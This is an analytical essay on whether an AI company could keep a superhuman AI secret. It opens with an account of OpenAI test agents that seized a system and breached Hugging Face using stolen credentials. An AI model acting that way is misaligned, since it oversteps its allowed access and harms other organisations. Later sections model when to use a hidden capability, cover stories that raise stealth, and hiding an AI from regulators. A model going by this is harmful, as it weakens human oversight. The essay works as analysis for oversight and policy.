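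Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was already selling a version of it. The other did most of the damage. It was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release, so outsiders might never have heard of it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff trace to agents in a security test. They let the test continue |
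| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI shuts down a system that the agents have taken over |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| July 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data |
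| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents again |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is the source for the date Hugging Face cut off access, and it also reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

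Hugging Face was therefore the first to notice the breach. OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized, but it didn't know that they had gone on to attack another company. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its own security team had discovered the activity, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the agents by the time the two companies talked.

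Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company caught them. It uses language models to sort through its security records for signs of trouble, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. It then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The breach had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

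Hugging Face could tell from the records that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without safeguards, and didn't mention an AI company's secret prototype. Like the cryptographers who suspected a trapdoor in DES, its investigators saw that something was unusual and looked for the cause among things they already knew about.

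Hugging Face learned the true cause only after OpenAI called. While investigating its own agents, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used for storage. The companies established the cause themselves nine days after the agents got in, without waiting for the law enforcement agencies that Hugging Face had alerted.

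The public learned of the prototype because of what it had done. OpenAI first described it as a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then said a week later that it had never planned to release the model. Because of the breach, the company also stopped all use of the model on July 25. A company that kept a superhuman AI idle might lose its secret in the same way if it tested the AI and the AI got out.

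The breach is a poor guide to how often deliberate intrusion would succeed. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, far more than a careful intruder would risk. OpenAI also called Hugging Face to help clean up, which a company that had sent the agents on purpose would not have done. Even without that call, the server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI.

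### How the two compare

Intrusion can bring a larger and faster gain than persuasion. If a company gains 2.4 months a year on its rivals through faster research, a single look at a rival's unpublished results might gain it as much as a year of that research. The gain shrinks as the company pulls ahead, because a rival two years behind has little worth stealing. A government's plans for regulating the company would still be valuable, though. Persuasion works more slowly and wears off, but it may only need to last until a vote, and the resulting law could stay in force for years after people had forgotten the argument.

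Intruders are much more likely to be noticed, because companies keep detailed security records and pay people to search them, while nobody keeps a record of why they changed their mind about a tax. The risk also grows with each attempt. If the owner of the computers has a 5 percent chance of noticing any one intrusion, a company that carries out 20 has a 64 percent chance of being noticed at least once. After each discovery, the intruder can also lose the use of the software flaw it relied on, which might otherwise have stayed secret and useful for a long time. After the July breach, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had found.

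Influence and intrusion are both difficult to attribute, but an intrusion can leave far stronger evidence than any statistical anomaly. The match between the stolen credentials in OpenAI's files and those in Hugging Face's records all but proved the cause, because two companies would almost never find the same credentials in unrelated investigations. A shift in opinion leaves no such identifying evidence. To trace one to a hidden AI, outsiders would probably need the instructions the company gave it or an employee willing to talk.

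## From an anomaly to an explanation and a response

Hugging Face took two days to shut out the agents that had broken into its systems, and another week to learn whose they were. Noticing that something is wrong and finding out why are separate steps. With a hidden AI there is also a third, because somebody with power over the company then has to act. If the three steps take N, A and R months, and the company needs S months to secure its advantage, exposure comes too late whenever

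N + A + R > S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders need 6 months to notice an anomaly, 12 to attribute it to a hidden AI and 6 to respond. That gives the company two years. If its research runs three times as fast as its rivals', it will be four years ahead by then, but if it runs only 1.2 times as fast, it will be about five months ahead.

Some responses, like Hugging Face's, don't require knowing who is responsible. A market maker that keeps losing to an anonymous trader can charge everyone more. But each such defense closes off only one source of gain. To stop the company itself, a government would have to identify it and would probably have to defend the decision in court.

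### Bernard Madoff's fund

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Harry Markopolos worked out that Madoff's returns were impossible while working for a competitor that wanted to copy them. He told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes of studying the fund's record in 2000 and had proved it in less than four hours (Markopolos, 2009, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE*).

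The fund had reported only 3 losing months out of 87, while the S&P 500 stock index had 28. If the fund had lost money as often as the index, 3 losing months would have been 5.7 standard deviations below the expected number. The fund claimed to be insured against falling prices, so some difference was normal, but Markopolos had other evidence. Madoff said he bought large American stocks and used options to limit his losses. Returns from that strategy should have had a correlation of 30 to 60 percent with the index, but his had 6 percent. There also weren't enough of those options in existence for a fund of that size.

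Explaining the anomaly took much longer. Markopolos thought that either the returns were fictional, or they were real and Madoff was earning them illegally by trading just ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. The second explanation resembles a hidden AI, because the profits would be real and the official story would hide their source. Markopolos could not rule it out in 2000 or 2001. He dropped it only as the fund grew so large that the brokerage customers would have noticed such trading.

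He wrote to the SEC five times. The sizes below are his estimates from the hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009).

| Date | Event | Size of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | First report to the SEC | $3 billion to $7 billion |
| October 2001 | Second report, with more evidence | $12 billion to $20 billion |
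| November 2005 | Third report, listing 29 warning signs | $30 billion |
| December 2008 | Madoff confesses | $50 billion |

The last figure includes profits that never existed, and the deposits investors lost were closer to $20 billion. Even so, most of the damage came after an expert had given the regulator proof. The suspicious record went back to 1993, and once the right person looked at it, that person noticed the problem within hours. The response took more than eight years and came only because Madoff confessed, after clients asked for more money than he had during the financial crisis.

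### Why the warnings failed

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no corruption and no interference by senior officials, and concluded that staff could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992. The agency had received six substantive complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations.

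Some of the staff didn't understand what they were investigating. In May 2006 an official at NASD, the brokerage industry's own regulator, answered their questions about options, which he called "extremely basic". He told them they weren't ready to question Madoff, but they did so two days later, according to extracts from the report in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

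SEC staff also deferred to Madoff. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reports that a senior examiner reminded younger colleagues how well connected he was. At one point investigators accepted his "gut feel" for the markets as the explanation for his returns.

The worst mistake was that nobody properly checked Madoff's trades with a third party. Examiners drafted a letter requesting trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Another time, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use replied that his account had shown no activity in the period in question. The SEC official who received the reply assumed Madoff had traded through a foreign broker. When investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the central depository that holds American securities, he thought he was finished, but they never called the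 depository.

An SEC investigator could have settled the matter with that call because an independent institution kept the records. No such institution records what an AI company's models can do. Cloud providers could tell how much computing power a company rents from them, and embedded evaluators could test the models the company shows them, but neither could confirm that the company has no other models.

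A Ponzi scheme also collapses once withdrawals exceed deposits, whereas profits from a working AI can pay for more computing power. For both reasons, a hidden AI could outlast Madoff's fraud. However, the SEC oversees thousands of firms and receives tens of thousands of complaints, while only a handful of companies could plausibly build a superhuman AI, and many people already watch them closely.

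### How much corporate fraud comes out

Famous frauds like Madoff's are the ones that somebody eventually exposed. To estimate how many frauds stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose enormous fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's other clients then had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers examined them with unusual suspicion.

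The researchers compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The calculation rests on two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's clients.

Suppose investigators found fraud at 6 percent of Andersen's former clients and 2 percent of the other companies. By the first assumption, the true rate was the same in both groups, and by the second it was 6 percent. Fraud at the other companies therefore had a one in three chance of being found under ordinary scrutiny.

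The actual ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the definition of fraud. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. This estimate uses both frauds that auditors detected and corrections to published accounts, because the second assumption is most plausible for these. If the extra scrutiny missed some fraud, the true chance of detection was lower than estimated.

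The first assumption holds up well. Before 2001, Andersen's clients looked no more dishonest than other companies on any of eight measures. From 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, investigators caught fraud in the two groups at similar rates.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators more than on investors, auditors or the SEC. Access to information and financial rewards both made people more likely to blow the whistle. A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI would therefore remove some of the people most likely to expose it.

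### Hiding a strength instead of a weakness

The one-third estimate concerns companies that made themselves look better than they were. A company with a hidden AI would make itself look worse, so fewer people would have a reason to complain. Dyck and colleagues note that specialist lawyers search a company's reports for misstatements whenever its share price drops sharply. If a company turned out to have a superhuman AI, its share price would probably rise, and the only shareholders with a grievance would be those who had already sold.

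Fraud usually leaves false statements in the accounts, while a company can often hide a strength by saying nothing. Dyck and colleagues doubt that even the scrutiny after Enron exposed every case where a company merely failed to disclose something. The chance of detecting a hidden AI from a company's published accounts is therefore probably below one third. But the one-third estimate covers ordinary large companies and doesn't apply directly to a few famous AI laboratories, where employees may also feel a stronger duty to speak out.

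The mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur is a closer comparison. In November 1963, it drilled into very rich copper and zinc ore near Timmins, Ontario, before it had bought much of the surrounding land. Its president told the exploration team to keep the discovery secret, even from other directors. The team concealed the hole and drilled another where it expected to find nothing.

By late March 1964 the company had bought enough land to resume drilling. Rumors reached the New York newspapers less than two weeks later. The company played them down, then announced the discovery on April 16. In 1968 an appeals court ruled that insiders who had bought shares before the announcement had broken the law, but it accepted that the company had a good business reason for the secrecy.

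The company needed to keep the secret for about four and a half months, and it kept it for about five. Outsiders found out quickly once drilling resumed, but the landowners had already sold by then.

### Why people might dismiss a true warning

Rumors about secret AI breakthroughs are common, and most have been wrong or exaggerated. In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that AGI had "been achieved internally," then added that he was joking. Two months later, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery connected with a project called Q*. The project seems to have led to the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024. OpenAI did have something new, but it was far less capable than the superhuman AI some readers imagined.

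AI companies also benefit from exaggeration, because it attracts investors and staff. Outsiders have learned to discount their claims, and they would discount a true one too. Suppose a newspaper hears 200 claims of a secret breakthrough a year and has time to investigate ten. If it can't tell at first which are true, a true claim has a 5 percent chance of being investigated. One reader of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* pointed out that a company could lower that chance by planting false leaks.

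Solid evidence would improve those odds, but much of what outsiders could see has an innocent explanation, and the same essay suggests several. A company that had replaced many of its researchers with AI could say it wanted a smaller, more talented team. It could explain not releasing a new model by saying the model kept cheating on its tasks. Data centers that serve customers look much like those that run AIs doing research. An outsider could try to calculate whether a company had more computing power than its customers needed, but would have to know how much each answer cost to produce.

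These explanations are convincing because they are often true. AI models sometimes cheat, and companies sometimes hold them back for safety. An investigator who assumed that every such explanation was a cover story would accuse many honest companies. The essay suggests that the decisive period might last only a few months, and an investigator could easily spend that long ruling out the innocent explanations.

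### What companies have to disclose

Disclosure rules could shorten all three delays, because outsiders would no longer have to infer everything from a company's results. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include use inside the company. But a company would be unlikely to adopt that reading voluntarily, and the main rules now in force leave large gaps.

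**Securities law.** Listed American companies, which now include Anthropic, must publish accounts every quarter and report certain events, such as a change of auditor, within four business days. Building a much better AI is not one of those events. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates the main antifraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A listed company could therefore be liable for falsely claiming that it had nothing better than its public models, but it could often lawfully say nothing. OpenAI is still private and has to publish much less.

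**California's SB 53**, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

However, the summaries are exempt from public records requests. They cover risks such as mass casualties or an AI escaping control, so an AI that was merely very good at trading or research might hardly appear in them. The duty also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, would be exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the possible gains.

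**The EU code of practice.** The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assess the risks of their most capable models during development and after release, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the European market. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on that market. One of its recitals says that a model used purely for internal processes should generally fall outside these rules if it isn't essential to a product or service for others. A company that used its hidden AI only for research could therefore argue that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

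**External auditors.** On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. This could reveal more than the other rules, since an auditor inside the company might see the research itself. But the commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so it is too early to say what the auditors will examine. An auditor who checks safety procedures might never ask how far ahead the company is. Safe Superintelligence is again not covered.

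Even a thorough auditor may have to keep the findings confidential. The audit could still shorten the delay if the auditor reported to a government able to act, but rivals and the public would know no more than before.

### Whether economic signs would come too late

If these rules fail, outsiders might still see the effects of a superhuman AI in the economy. But in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that these effects could well appear after what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

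He argues that more capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but that the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. It would be a coincidence if they arrived together. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to become cheaper than people at many jobs, and companies have to build factories and displace established competitors. A single system that cost $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive for most of that work, but it might be good enough to guide a political faction to power.

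One of his scenarios is close to a hidden capability. In a cold war between superpowers, the best AI research might not be for sale. The technology could speed up growth, but its owners would hoard it.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Anyone relying on growth figures to detect Europe's decisive advantage would have been about 150 years late. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy and accepts that growth could also speed up years before a point of no return.

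Others expect the economic signs to come first. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now, which would be obvious. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform everything, somebody will build a slightly weaker one that is very profitable. Many companies would be selling such systems, and governments would have time to react.

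*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* allows for such a period. Its best guess was that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power as an AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. But this estimate is about what AI could do, and AI's visible effects depend on how much of that work people give it.

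*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that gradual progress can also stay invisible in national statistics for a long time. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.8 in the fourth, which economists could easily attribute to something else. It adds about 6 points in the seventh year and about 34 in the tenth. Although AI grows at a steady rate, an observer who needed to see two extra points of growth would notice nothing until the sixth year.

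Christiano's side was right that AI would become famous and very profitable before anyone was known to have a superhuman one. A warning in 2026 would therefore reach people who already take the subject seriously, and they should respond sooner and perhaps trace the anomaly to its source sooner. But the boom is built on models that everyone can buy, so it doesn't reveal what one company has kept for itself. The prediction of gradual change is reassuring only if the leading companies' abilities stay close, because then no hidden AI could be far ahead of the public ones.

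## When to use a secret, and what it is worth unused

If discovery would end a company's advantage, the company has to decide when using its hidden AI is worth the risk. Spies and generals have long faced the same choice. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies it for double agents, cracked codes and new weapons, which may all stop working once an opponent has seen what they do.

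The political scientist Robert Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game. The payoffs he gives match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop at any roll and collect $3 for every spot on the die. Stopping at the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better earns $8.25 on average, the most any strategy can. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, costing $21, to collect $18.

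### The value of a secret

In 2014 Axelrod and Rumen Iliev adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, use these quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the secret now. The owner knows today's stakes and how often each level comes up, but not when the next big opportunity will come.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use the secret. G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the owner does use it.
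- The discount, w, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the secret still works next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it still works next year if the owner does not use it now.

Let V be the value of the secret to its owner. If today's stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of still holding a secret worth V next year, so the total is G(T) + wSV. If the stakes are too low, the owner waits, and the secret is worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

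V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

Moving all the terms with V to one side gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Suppose a roll of a die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the secret halves its chance of surviving, so that S = P/2. If P is 0.9 and the owner waits for a three or better, the stakes are high enough in two years out of three, and the average gain in those years is 4.5. The top of the fraction is then 3 and the bottom is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, so the secret is worth about 6.52. Axelrod and Iliev repeat the calculation for other values.

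| Persistence | Use at any stakes | Wait for 2 | Wait for 3 | Wait for 4 | Wait for 6 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.19 | 2.68 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 5.11 | 5.27 | 5.17 | 4.74 | 2.37 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.88 | 6.32 | 6.52 | 6.37 | 3.88 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.02 | 7.50 | 7.69 | 5.71 | 4 |

There is a shorter way to find the best threshold. Using the secret today brings in s but lowers its chance of surviving from P to S, which costs the owner w(P − S)V. The owner should therefore use it whenever

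s ≥ w(P − S)V.

With P at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.52 = 2.64, so stakes of 1 or 2 are too low and 3 is enough.

Higher persistence favors waiting, because the secret will probably still work when a better opportunity comes. Higher stealth favors acting sooner, because the owner can probably use the secret again next year. Rare but enormous opportunities also favor waiting. If the six faces of the die were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with the same persistence and stealth should wait for a 16 or a 32, which come up in one year out of three on average.

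A secret that its owner never uses is worth nothing in this model. If the threshold T is higher than the stakes s can ever go, Pr(s ≥ T) is zero and so is the secret's value V. An unused secret is therefore valuable only because its owner can use it later, and that value falls every year. After k years of waiting, it is (wP)^k times the secret's initial value. With a persistence of 0.9, an owner who waits a year keeps 81 percent of the value.

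Real secrets differ widely in persistence. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which puts P close to 1. Those figures predate AI agents that can search for flaws, so persistence is probably lower now. When more people look for flaws, each flaw is less persistent, and its owner should use it sooner.

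Axelrod and Iliev think China once used a secret advantage much too early. In 2010 it supplied 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, materials that electronics makers need. Other countries bought the cheap Chinese supply and closed their own mines, so China's power to cut them off could have lasted for years. In September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped its exports. Japan released the captain within three days. Then Japan, the United States and others invested in mines elsewhere, and China couldn't make the same threat again. The advantage had high persistence and very low stealth, so China would have done better to save it for something more important than the captain's release.

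### How long an AI stays exclusive

A hidden AI loses most of its value when a rival builds one just as good. Suppose there is an even chance of that happening in any four months. Then P, the chance that the company is still alone after a year, is ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125. With the die and the same assumption about stealth, the right-hand side of the rule is about 0.2, so the company should use the AI at once, even at the lowest stakes and even if a single use is certain to give the secret away. A company that waited a year would keep only about 11 percent of the AI's value.

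The answer depends somewhat on how often opportunities arise. If the die were rolled every month, monthly persistence would be about 0.84. If stealth were again half of that, the best threshold would be 3. The company would still usually use its AI at the first or second opportunity, but it would skip the worst ones.

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. This is only a rough guide to how long a hidden AI would stay exclusive. Epoch compared public models, so it didn't measure how far ahead a company's internal models are. Developers of open models can also study public closed models and train on their answers. They couldn't do this with an AI they had never heard of, so a hidden lead would last longer. But the company's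 closest rivals are other closed laboratories, which may be much less than four months behind. An average lag of four months also doesn't mean that the secret has an even chance of lasting four months. If every rival took exactly four months to catch up, for example, the secret would be certain to last that long and would be worthless afterward.

### Where an AI does not fit the model

In the model, chance sets the stakes, like the roll of a die. Axelrod said in 1979 that he was assuming the stakes did not depend on whether the owner used the secret, and Axelrod and Iliev left out the case where they do. With AI, the gains compound, because a company that uses its AI for research this year has a better AI next year and can gain more from every later opportunity.

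The rule is easy to adjust for this. If using the secret once raises all later stakes by a fraction g, the owner should use it whenever

s ≥ w[P − (1 + g)S]V.

When stealth is half of persistence and one use doubles all later gains, the bracket is zero, and waiting never pays.

Persistence can also rise if a company uses its AI for research and moves further ahead of its rivals. Suppose that each month of extra lead adds a month to the time in which a rival has an even chance of catching up. A modest speedup, estimated earlier to add 2.4 months of lead a year, would raise that time from four months to 6.4 and P from 0.125 to only about 0.27. If the company's research ran three times as fast as its rivals', it would gain 24 months of lead in a year and P would be about 0.74.

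Stealth depends on what the company does with the AI. Research that stays on its own computers adds almost nothing to the risk of discovery, so S is nearly equal to P. The expected loss from using the AI, w(P − S)V, is then close to zero, and even a tiny gain is worth taking. Trading and product launches have lower stealth. A company trying to get the most from its AI would therefore start the research immediately, and as its lead and its persistence grew, it would have more reason to put off anything conspicuous. On these assumptions, hiding the AI without using it is a poor way to gain an advantage, because secret research carries about the same risk of exposure and leaves the company with a better AI.

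A company might still keep its AI idle because it thought the AI was dangerous. The model can account for this danger by making some gains negative. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the owner has to count indirect losses. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm avoided detection for 17 months, but its code unexpectedly escaped, and its makers had broken a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer.

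### Ultra and the invented sightings

Britain had to solve this problem every day during the Second World War. From 1940 its codebreakers at Bletchley Park regularly read German air force messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and from mid-1941 they read many more, including the navy's. Ultra was the name for what they learned from the enemy's most important ciphers. If the Germans had realized this was happening, they could have made their ciphers safe again, so every use of Ultra put the rest of it at risk.

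*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) describes how the British kept their codebreaking secret while acting on it. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. He said that at some stages of the war the British sank 40 to 60 percent of the ships carrying supplies from southern Europe to the German and Italian forces in North Africa. They usually knew about the sailings from decrypted messages, but before they attacked any ship, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a report that the enemy would intercept. The crew didn't know that commanders had put them there on purpose. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft there.

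Hiding Ultra was harder in the Atlantic, because the British mainly used it to steer convoys away from German submarines, and they couldn't stage a sighting to explain why a convoy never appeared. As the number of U-boats at sea rose, they found fewer convoys, the kind of anomaly that should have exposed the secret. So the British spread a story about miraculous radar that could detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. They told their pilots to repeat it if captured and questioned, and let captured U-boat crews write home about it.

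The Germans suspected that Enigma had been broken and held an inquiry, but their cipher experts insisted that the machine was safe, so they blamed radar. They also dismissed a warning from the Italians. They had considered the right explanation but rejected it because they couldn't imagine the methods and machines that Bletchley had developed. Outsiders might reject a superhuman AI as an explanation for similar reasons.

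A cover story of this kind raises stealth. In the model, with the die and a persistence of 0.8, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1 and raises the secret's value from 5.77 to 9.46. The owner can use the secret more often and still keep it longer. An AI company's equivalent would be to announce a modest new model just before releasing products that a much better one had designed.

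*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) credits Ultra alone with the first defeat of the U-boats. They sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Allowing for the growing number of U-boats, Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. In his 1993 talk, Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. He had to imagine several campaigns that never took place, so this estimate is much less certain than the shipping figures.

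### What the secrecy cost

The British rules for Ultra appear in an agreement that the U.S. War Department (1943) approved when it began sharing the work. Commanders could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed unless they had also sent out reconnaissance. Orders to lower units could never include the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, and pilots could hear only details that might have come from another source. Under the rules, a "momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of compromising the source. In the model, following this rule means keeping the threshold high.

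All this took time, aircraft and submarines. The intelligence also went out of date quickly. Hinsley says an Enigma message was no use a week late. According to *Enigma cipher machine*, from Teaching History with 100 Objects, commanders sometimes couldn't use the intelligence at all because they had no cover story in time. There is no count of how many chances they lost this way.

Secrecy also kept Ultra from people who could have used it. The rules limited it to senior commanders and a few of their staff, who had to burn each message after acting on it. In October 1940 Churchill complained that a "vast congregation" was seeing such material and wanted names struck off the list, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

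Britain gave its Soviet allies only summaries, with a false story that they came from senior German officers by way of Switzerland. The British feared giving them more because the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted. A Soviet agent at Bletchley was handing over actual decrypts, so the Soviet government learned the true source and kept quiet about it.

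The public didn't learn about Ultra until 1974. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, was astonished by how little anyone had speculated about it before then, even though thousands of people had worked at Bletchley and historians had spent decades writing about battles that Ultra helped decide.

### Coventry

The best-known story about keeping Ultra secret is that Churchill knew in advance that the Germans would bomb Coventry and chose not to warn anyone. More than 400 bombers attacked the city on the night of November 14, 1940, and killed about 600 people.

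McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to three books from the 1970s, which contradict one another. In one, a decrypt naming Coventry arrived at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid; in another, Churchill had known for two days; in the third, an intelligence chief advised him to let the city burn. McIver was writing for a magazine devoted to Churchill and clearly wanted to defend him, but the records support McIver's main point.

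The National Archives' *Note on German Operation “Moonlight Sonata”, and Counter Plan “Cold Water”* (1940) records what the Air Staff knew. On November 11 a German prisoner told his roommate that a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham would take place between the 15th and the 20th. The same day, another source reported plans for a giant raid code-named Moonlight Sonata. By the next day the Air Staff believed that a heavy attack was likely at the full moon, with three alternative target areas. Early on the 14th it sent out orders to jam the German navigation beams, attack the bombers' airfields and mount the strongest possible night defenses, so officials were trying to stop the raid.

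Coventry's name had come up, but nobody had firmly connected it with that night. According to McIver, a decrypt on November 12 also mentioned raids on Coventry, Birmingham and Wolverhampton, but the Air Ministry didn't link it to Moonlight Sonata. Many officials expected the bombers to attack London. On the afternoon of the 14th, one of Churchill's private secretaries wrote in his diary that the Air Ministry was finding it hard to determine the destination. Churchill read the latest messages on his way to the country, turned back to London, and later waited on the Air Ministry roof for bombers that didn't come.

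The codebreakers had no better information. Ghost Bombers, a website that has studied the surviving decrypts, found a message about the night's target, which added that no details were yet available. The Week's *History detective* cites testimony from codebreakers who had failed to break the relevant cipher that day. Hinsley dismisses claims that Ultra was of any value during the Blitz. The evidence is strong that Churchill never had to choose between Coventry and Ultra. The story that he did probably seems plausible because commanders really did have to give up smaller advantages under the rules for Ultra.

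### Revealing a secret to gain influence

Ultra helped Britain because British commanders acted on it. An unused weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a working machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told anyone about it yet.

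Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an opponent learns about them. Revealing one can bring political influence, but the opponent may then find a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they responded, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. Announcing such a capability without proof may not help, because an opponent can dismiss the claim as a bluff.

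According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (2019), a government is more likely to reveal a capability when it could replace it, because the capability isn't unique, and when the opponent would probably struggle to respond. Both conditions held in 1983, when the United States revealed intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that the Soviets were lying about how they had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept those messages was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were slow to change. But the Americans kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an alleged program for disrupting Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it relied on.

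The first condition implies that a company should hide a superhuman AI, because the company has nothing to replace it with. The second condition depends on who finds out. A rival two years behind couldn't respond quickly, so a company with that lead would risk little by letting the rival know. But a government could order the company to stop, which is an easy countermeasure if the government can enforce the order. The company would therefore have more reason to hide the AI from regulators than from competitors, although a competitor might tell the regulators.

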